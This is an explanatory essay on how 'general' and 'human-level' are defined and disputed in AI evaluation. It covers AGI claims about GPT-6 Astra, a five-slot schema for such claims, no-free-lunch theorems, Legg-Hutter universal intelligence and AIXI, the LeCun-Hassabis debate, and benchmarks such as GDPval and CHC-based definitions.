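# How "general" and "human" are defined and disputed in AI evaluation

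## What do "general" and "human-level" leave unspecified?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as playing chess. People agree on little beyond that. They differ over how wide the range must be, which humans to compare the system with, and how to test whether it qualifies, so one competent observer can count a system as AGI while another thinks it falls well short.

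On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Some AI experts questioned Brockman's claim, Information Age reported. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*).

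Both camps were looking at largely the same results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that an AI agent must work out without instructions, Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around the model. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a benchmark of multi-step workflows. Someone who cares most about mathematics and someone who cares most about office work can both read those figures correctly and still disagree about them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which sets Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

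Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman at the press briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies as AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier.

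Earlier in 2026, Huang had offered a modest definition of AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts that he considered AGI achieved if an AI agent could create an app that goes briefly viral and is worth a billion dollars, though he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there", and by September he said he was there. Brockman attached no test to either statement, so nobody can tell whether a better model or a looser threshold explains the change.

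### A short history of the term

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, credits Mark Gubrud with the first use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in a 1997 paper. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, coined the phrase independently as a title for a book by Goertzel. The book describes AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was built.

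Gubrud measures the machine against the human brain and human jobs. The description in Goertzel's book doesn't mention humans, and it requires the ability to learn new things, which Gubrud's wording mentions only in passing. The researchers around Goertzel wanted to revive the ambition of building thinking machines after funding and interest had gone elsewhere in the 1990s. They expected such machines to surpass the human level, which Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point."

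People later merged the two ideas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He wants to separate generality from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them for almost anything. By that definition AGI arrived years ago, as he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, denies that today's machines are general, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Astra's scores cannot settle whether to judge generality by the range of tasks a system can attempt, as Agüera y Arcas does, or by how much data it needs to learn, as Bach does.

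### From a word to a measurement

Operationalising a concept means defining a procedure to measure it. For example, a doctor can assess a patient's fitness by timing a two-kilometre walk. Two doctors who follow this procedure get numbers they can compare, even though the time is not fitness itself. Alan Turing did this for machine intelligence in 1950 when he set aside the question of what intelligence is and asked whether a person in conversation could tell the machine from a human, as Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

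For AI, the procedure is usually a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, an arithmetic exam full of long English sentences also tests reading when the pupils are still learning English, so a teacher can't tell from a low mark which skill a pupil lacks.

A similar problem affects AI benchmarks and is harder to fix. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a score reflects "the joint product of capacity and exposure". A system may fail because it lacks an ability or because its training never covered the subject, and it may succeed because it reasons well or because the test items were in its training data. Developers do not publish those data, so outsiders cannot correct scores for this exposure. Burnell and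 colleagues propose private test items and independent auditing, which would keep the exact questions out of training. A developer could still train a system on thousands of similar questions, and how much similarity is too much depends on what the test is meant to measure.

Judging whether a score of 70 on the spelling test is human-level requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same items, and a reference population, which is the group the sample represents. A score of 70 may be excellent for a ten-year-old but poor for a proofreader. Burnell and colleagues would sample adults to represent the population, but include only those with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks call for knowledge that people usually finish acquiring in adulthood and through schooling. Their reason is sensible, but choosing a different population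 would change the score that counts as human-level.

### Human-level and human-like

People often use "human-level" and "human-like" interchangeably. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define human-level intelligence as achieving as much as people do and human-like intelligence as working the way people do, and neither implies the other. A calculator, for example, adds better than any person but by quite different means. A faithful simulation of a confused beginner would be human-like but far below the level of a competent adult.

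The distinction also applies to errors. Suppose a person and a program each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but the person makes mistakes on long calculations and the program on questions a child could answer. They perform at the same level but make different kinds of errors, so an employer who checks the program's work where people usually go wrong will check the wrong places. Turing's test mixes level with likeness to humans, because a machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would be recognized as a machine for being too good.

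Language and reasoning seem to be less separable in language models than in people. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas finds no clean separation between language and reasoning in the models. This difference doesn't settle whether the models perform at human level. Burnell and colleagues accordingly measure what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a definition based only on outward performance gives researchers no guidance on what to build. They may be right, but a claim that a system has reached human level is about what the system can do, and one can test it without a theory of how it works. What follows deals with human-level claims unless it says otherwise.

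### A schema with five slots

Such a claim becomes checkable when it takes the following form. A system passes if, on a share *s* of tasks drawn from a distribution *D*, it does at least as well as the *q*-th percentile of a population *H*, under conditions *C*. In symbols, let *a(t)* be the system's score on task *t*, and *h(t)* the score at the *q*-th percentile of *H* on that task, both under conditions *C*. The system passes when

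Pr[ *a(t)* ≥ *h(t)* ] ≥ *s*, for tasks *t* drawn from *D*.

The task distribution *D* consists of the tasks a claim covers and the weight each of them carries. Together, *D* and *s* specify what "general" means. "Human-level" is specified by *H*, the group of people used for comparison, and *q*, the level of skill within that group. The conditions *C* cover time limits, tools, the number of attempts and, for an AI system, the harness, which is the software that gives a model memory and a way to act during a test. Neither term refers to *C*, which may be why public claims so often omit it.

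The same scores can pass or fail a test of general, human-level ability depending on the comparison group and the task weights. In a hypothetical test, ten tasks have equal weight and a system must succeed on 80 per cent of them. A system that matches the median adult on nine tasks, but the median professional in the relevant trade on only four, passes when compared with adults and fails when compared with professionals. If the one task it fails against adults carries 30 per cent of the total weight, because that task fills so much of the working day, its weighted success rate against adults drops from 90 to 70 per cent and it fails that comparison too.

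Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the conditions slot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the model scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up where it kept its own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, discards that reasoning after every move in its standard set-up so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. Astra scored 62.7 per cent there. The standard set-up suits ranking models, while the other suits estimating what this model can do with its memory intact. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, but concede the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

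### Three definitions in the schema

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of the five slots, this definition comes closest to filling *s*, since "most" presumably means more than half. But it doesn't specify whether economically valuable work is counted by occupations, hours or wages, and a system that does many low-paid tasks and few high-paid ones will look very different under each count. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average adult or the person who now holds the job. "Highly autonomous" partly fills *C* by ruling out a human who directs every step, but leaves time and cost unspecified.

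Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a broader milestone, a system that exhibits "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". Here *s* is 100 per cent and *D* covers cognition, paid or unpaid. The phrase is ambiguous about *H* and *q* because it may mean whatever a typical person can do or whatever any person can do. Under the second reading, one machine would have to equal both the best mathematician and the best novelist.

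The same paper fills most of these gaps with a protocol that tests ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, with the sample of educated adults as the baseline. It describes what scoring above the median or at the 99th percentile on all ten would mean, but names neither as the threshold for AGI. A system exactly at the median on every faculty equals or beats half the sample on each one, but not half the sample on all ten at once. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all of them. If they followed a normal distribution and every pair correlated at 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven.

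François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula also accounts for prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize pursues the same idea, and AGI Society gives its aim as measuring progress toward systems that acquire new skills efficiently.

| Slot | OpenAI's charter | Google DeepMind's phrase | Chollet's skill acquisition |
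|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and weights (*D*) | Economically valuable work; no weights | Human cognition; no weights | Tasks new to the system; no weights |
| Share of tasks (*s*) | "Most" | All | Empty |
| Population (*H*) | "Humans" | "Humans" | Empty |
| Percentile (*q*) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Conditions (*C*) | High autonomy; otherwise empty | Empty | Prior knowledge and experience count; otherwise empty |
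| Quantity scored | Performance | Performance | Efficiency of learning |

The last row matters most for Chollet. If two systems solve the same puzzle equally well, one after ten practice puzzles and the other after ten million, their scores *a(t)* are equal in the schema as it stands. Chollet would rank the first far above the second. Adjusting *s* or *q* cannot reproduce his ranking, because he compares a different quantity. The schema still works if *a(t)* and *h(t)* stand for speed of learning, but then all five slots need filling again.

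Results on ARC-AGI-3 can roughly fill these slots. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, according to Business Standard, which reports the figure alongside the 99.9 per cent run. Here *D* is the levels of the benchmark, *s* is 96 per cent, *H* is the group of testers, *q* is 50 and *C* is the harness that preserved the model's reasoning. (The number of actions within a test is only a proxy for learning, since it leaves out everything the model absorbed in training.) The claim is now specific enough to check. ARC Prize nonetheless denies that the result proves AGI, because the benchmark's environments are closed and rule-bound in a way that the world is not. This is an objection to *D*, which can be clearly specified and still be too narrow for the claim to count as "general".

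### Concept elasticity

A term has concept elasticity when its users attach different tests and thresholds to the same wording. Two speakers can both say "AGI" but put different values into the schema's slots, or score a different quantity, without the difference showing in the word. Huang's billion-dollar app reduces *D* to a single task. In the months before Astra, Brockman meant "almost" any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. Fortune (2026), reporting on the launch, wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. OpenAI's charter uses the words "most" and "outperform", so Fortune's paraphrase changes *s* from most work to all of it and lowers the standard on each task from beating people to equalling them.

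Some disputes about AGI disappear when both sides specify their definitions this way. If Agüera y Arcas and Bach each wrote down their values for the slots and the quantity they score, they might well agree on what current models can do and disagree only about how to use a word. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suspect that many competing definitions similarly use the same term to answer different questions. Other disputes remain, because the choice of values can itself be a serious matter. For example, counting only paid work in *D* means deciding that caring for one's own children does not bear on general intelligence. That decision needs its own defence, and theories of contested concepts have more to offer on this point.

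Elastic definitions can serve either side of the dispute. For decades, as Musser recounts, the field responded to each success in chess, Go or conversation by redrawing the boundary to exclude machines, and now the leading AI companies are trying to make the boundary disappear. Commercial motives may play a part. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang's post also promoted the Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained Astra, and that he had recently dismissed the term "AGI" as effectively meaningless. A commercial motive does not make his claim false, but it is a good reason to ask him for the five values.

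## Can any system be general over all possible tasks?

The most ambitious way to fill the task slot *D* is with every possible task. A system that did well on all of them would be general by anyone's standard. Including every task settles which tasks to include but not how much each one counts, and whether any system can be general over all of them depends almost entirely on those weights.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

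In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a result about programs that learn from examples, and in 1997 he and William Macready published a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems. A very small example shows how they work.

Three inputs are each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has to predict the third label from the first two. One learner, the repeater, is built on the assumption that neighbouring labels match, so it always predicts the second label. Another, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite. There are eight ways to label three inputs.

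| Label 1 (seen) | Label 2 (seen) | Label 3 (unseen) | Repeater | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

After seeing 1 and 1, for example, the repeater predicts 1 and the contrarian predicts 0, so the repeater is right only when the third label is 1 and the contrarian only when it is 0.

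Each learner is right in four cases out of eight, and no other rule would do better. The labellings come in pairs that agree on the two seen labels and differ on the third, so a prediction that is right for one labelling is wrong for the other. The same argument holds for a million inputs if every labelling counts equally and only unseen inputs count towards the score. In optimisation, a program that seeks a landscape's highest point by walking uphill does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that walks downhill, as long as neither visits the same spot twice.

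So no learner is best when all problems have equal weight, but problems do not have equal weight in the real world. If the labellings 000 and 111 each turn up 35 per cent of the time and the other six 5 per cent each, the repeater is right 80 per cent of the time and the contrarian 20 per cent. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a long passage in which Chollet argues that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe do not follow one. Most labellings of a large set of inputs have no pattern, and few people mind that a system can't predict random labels.

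An AI system that holds many algorithms and chooses among them is still subject to the theorems, although Yampolskiy thinks it would escape them. A program that looks at two labels and then decides whether to act as the repeater or the contrarian is itself a rule for making a prediction from two labels, so it too is right half the time.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This argument works if the tasks get equal shares and have nothing in common. But someone who learns to read gets better at law, cooking and chemistry at once. And if the weights given to tasks fall off quickly enough, a system can neglect nearly all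 of them and lose very little.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose weights of that kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*.

The agent *π* is any rule that uses everything that has happened so far to pick the next action. After each action, an environment *μ* returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head wins half the time with fair coins, but if the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better.

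*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. The set *E* contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, so it is infinite.

*K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

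Some environments must have more weight than others, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

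On this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low because it earns reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nowhere else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward ranks above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, since Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Hutter thought that much of the human brain was "quite specialised" for the human senses and that humans might not score high.

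The formula specifies *D* completely, including both tasks and weights, and needs no human population for comparison. Finite resources alone don't rule out a high score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for a closely related version, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for a large enough number of initial steps. The table would be enormous, so Goldfeder and colleagues may still be right that strong performance over all computable environments is out of reach in practice.

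### A change of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. For example, agent 1 might earn the full reward of 1 in environment A and nothing anywhere else, while agent 2 does the same in environment B. If *K*(A) = 2 and *K*(B) = 5, agent 1 scores 2⁻² = 1/4 and agent 2 scores 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. On a second machine that works like the first but swaps the lengths of the two descriptions, agent 1 scores 1/32 and agent 2 scores 1/4, so their ranking reverses even though the agents and environments are the same.

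Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few bits hardly matter when measuring a million-bit file. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of three bits changes the weight of an environment by a factor of eight.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

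Three years later Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where one particular first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none, and share the remaining 0.001 among all environments. This weighting is legitimate because every environment still has a positive weight. Each agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. If AIXI's first action is the one that brings no reward, AIXI scores close to the bottom. A related construction can put any computable policy close to the top, including the policy of doing nothing.

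The choice of machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. If AIXI initially gives this environment enough weight, it will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and it will never learn that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. When predicting bits, such an AIXI could stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

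Pareto optimality is a weaker kind of optimality that needs no weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Hutter's proof that AIXI has this property. But Leike and Hutter show that over all computable environments every policy has it, even doing nothing, because for each policy some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes its rival's. Pareto optimality therefore cannot support a claim of generality.

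### Natural machines and smaller worlds

Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding machines contrived to make AIXI perform badly. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred set of machines from how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to admit only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only replaces the choice of machines with the choice of a reference machine.

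A further problem is that a limit on program length might well fail to exclude the machine that makes AIXI dogmatic. By their own figures, for a threshold reward of one in a thousand, this machine needs at most about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate this one grows with the complexity of the policy that AIXI is made to follow, but doing nothing is a very simple policy.

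Restricting the environments works better. In some environments no mistake is permanent, because the agent can always get from any situation to any other. If the agent can also observe its situation fully and plans ever further ahead, a learner like AIXI approaches the best possible performance there, whatever weights it started with. Threats of eternal punishment no longer matter, because the agent can always recover. However, the guarantee concerns long-run performance and is little help in judging which of two agents is better after an hour. It also excludes much of ordinary life, where some mistakes, such as falling off a cliff, can be permanent.

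José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test is a more modest alternative made up of sequence puzzles. In one, the test-taker has to find the letter that comes after a, d, g, j, which is m. Every puzzle has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so a moderate change of reference machine is less likely to change the correct answer. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this advantage but object that the puzzles are passive, because the test-taker only predicts a sequence and never has to act in an environment that responds.

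Narrowing the range of test environments also changes which agents score highest. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI would, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A measure confined to roads would therefore favour Google's system, which would be useful to someone buying a car, but it would not measure generality.

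Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, blames the practice of scoring software separately from the hardware it runs on and the world it acts in. He would describe body, environment and goals together, and count one system as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. This comparison needs no weights, but it cannot rank agents 1 and 2 above, since each completes tasks that the other fails. The same is probably true of most pairs of real systems, and certainly of a chess program and a cook.

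### Are people general?

If no finite system does well at everything, people don't either, and some researchers conclude that "general" is the wrong word for human intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has held this view for years. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". On a podcast in December 2025, he said more bluntly that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people are terrible at because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

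Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch theorems' practical lesson that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But he wrote that a general architecture is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

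Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied two months later that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot see the problems they are unable to handle.

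Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that humans are not general intelligences. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so his argument needs only one task that some agent can learn and no human can. His candidates include recovering a password from the sound of typing and telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. It is less clear than he suggests whether people could learn these skills with years of training. He proposes to check by estimating how long a person would need to learn a task and seeing whether that exceeds a lifetime of 120 years.

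His paper includes a thought experiment from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of these nerves in infancy and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed but random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. Nobody has done the experiment. If he is right, the visual cortex, like the repeater in the table, relies on neighbouring inputs being related and does badly when they aren't.

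Hassabis could accept all this. With a list of the signals, unlimited paper and unlimited time, a person could work out by hand how the signals were shuffled and reconstruct the picture, perhaps taking a century per frame. This counts as success under Hassabis's conditions, but LeCun would say the person is blind. They disagree about the slot *D*, where LeCun includes every possible function and Hassabis only computable ones, and at least as much about the conditions *C*.

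| | Tasks (*D*) | Conditions (*C*) | Are people general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and co-authors | All possible functions | Finite memory, time and attention | No |
| Hassabis | Anything computable | Enough time, memory and data | Very nearly |
| Yampolskiy | Anything some agent can learn | No computer, one lifetime | No |
| Chollet | Tasks within human experience | Not stated | Yes, in a limited sense |

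The two men agree on the facts more than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialise and that machines play better chess than people. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January 2026 that current language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Commenters in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* read LeCun's complaint as one about terminology, since he expects machines to surpass people eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Whether the brain approximates a Turing machine remains an open factual question. LeCun and his co-authors call this far from obvious but say their argument does not depend on it.

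Neither Hassabis's standard nor LeCun's is much use for sorting real systems. Hassabis's is very easy to meet, because even a home computer from the 1980s could run any learning program if it had unlimited memory and time. LeCun's is impossible to meet. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that no real-world system will have indefinite generality, given limits on time and space. Yampolskiy accepts an odd consequence of his own definition, that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

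Goldfeder and colleagues regard Chollet's phrase, general "in a limited sense", as a contradiction in terms. They insist that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, and a field that equates "general" with "human" may indeed overlook useful things that no human can do. But people often use "general" in a limited sense. A general hospital, for example, treats most of the illnesses that bring people to it and sends the rest elsewhere. The word is informative there because everyone knows roughly which patients a hospital is for. People have no such shared understanding of which tasks an AI system is for, so anyone who calls one general has to say which range of tasks they mean.

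## Which tasks should count, and how much should each weigh?

AI researchers have often settled for whatever tasks their datasets happened to cover. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare the result to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly contains everything. The visitor walks through a room of carrots and a hall of tall things, and then reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

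Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests. Many researchers took high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and argue that even these more modest claims fail, because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. They would expect the tasks in a real test of general ability to be chosen systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved, but the tasks they found looked to them like "samples of convenience". They also recall Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that machine-learning researchers had competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms, with no visible benefit to botany or mycology.

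A finite test can represent a much larger set of tasks, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can represent a whole country, if there is a list to sample from and a rule for sampling. Benchmarks of general ability lacked an agreed list. The EU's legal definition of a general-purpose AI model refers to a wide range of tasks but does not list them. Since 2021 researchers have tried two candidates, official statistics on paid work and psychologists' catalogue of mental abilities. A single model such as GPT-5 can now attempt tasks from both, whereas an image classifier from 2021 could not take a language test.

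### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company later published a benchmark of such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* starts from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer.

To check this last condition, they used O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A language model, GPT-4o, classified every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and journalism, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

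OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations to write the tasks. The recruits needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and the scores below come from that subset.

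Another professional from the same occupation grades the work by ranking two or more unlabelled products, some by a model and some by a human expert, against the original request. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used long dashes. Two people who graded the same product agreed only 71 per cent of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie.

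Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with graders judging 47.6 per cent of its products to be at least as good as the human expert's. (Patwardhan and colleagues also describe this as "just over half" of the tasks, which contradicts their own figure.) Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9 per cent for that model, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

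These percentages count ties as successes, so when there are ties, a model as good as the experts would score above 50 per cent. If two equally good professionals competed and the graders called a tie in a fifth of the cases, each would win 40 per cent of them and score 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore probably further behind the experts than its score of 47.6 per cent suggests. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1 per cent of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70 per cent or more were ties.

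The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 220 tasks, but it compares models with one another. At first it used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current version uses a panel of judges and gives each model a chess-style rating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but they can't show whether the best model is as good as a professional.

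### What a wage leaves out

Patwardhan told Axios that GDPval was a key way for OpenAI to measure its progress towards AGI (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). Even a perfect score would not satisfy the charter, though, because the benchmark leaves out much of the economy. It excludes manual work and tasks that depend on confidential personal information, proprietary software, talking to other people or know-how that workers rarely write down. The published subset covers 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks counted in the paper, or 14 per cent.

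The tasks are also unusually well explained. At work, people can spend much of the day finding out what the boss wants and where the figures are. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

Unpaid work gets no weight, because occupations enter the list based on wages. By this standard, an accountant does economically valuable work when she prepares a client's tax return, but not when she prepares her mother's for free. Excluding unpaid work may be acceptable for forecasting AI's effect on payrolls, but it is hard to defend in a measure of general intelligence, since the accountant uses the same skills in both cases.

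A task's value also has no effect on how much it counts. OpenAI estimates that the 220 tasks range in value from $12.59 to $4,114.20, but all count equally. An occupation must have high total earnings to be included, but every included occupation supplies five tasks. The models in the first round did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so weighting by hours of work would have lowered their scores.

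A win rate also counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked additional professionals to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. Most often they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. An employer would accept many slightly weaker reports to avoid one such error.

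### Mental abilities

Psychologists have been compiling a different list for over a century. Suppose a thousand people take six tests, three verbal and three spatial. If people who do well on one verbal test tend to do well on the other two, and the same is true of the spatial tests, then two abilities could explain most of the pattern. Factor analysis is the statistical method that finds such clusters. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) combines the results of many such studies. It groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering word pairs, into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. A single general factor at the top accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

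*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using this literature. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, and its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Following CHC, it divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, and an AI needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

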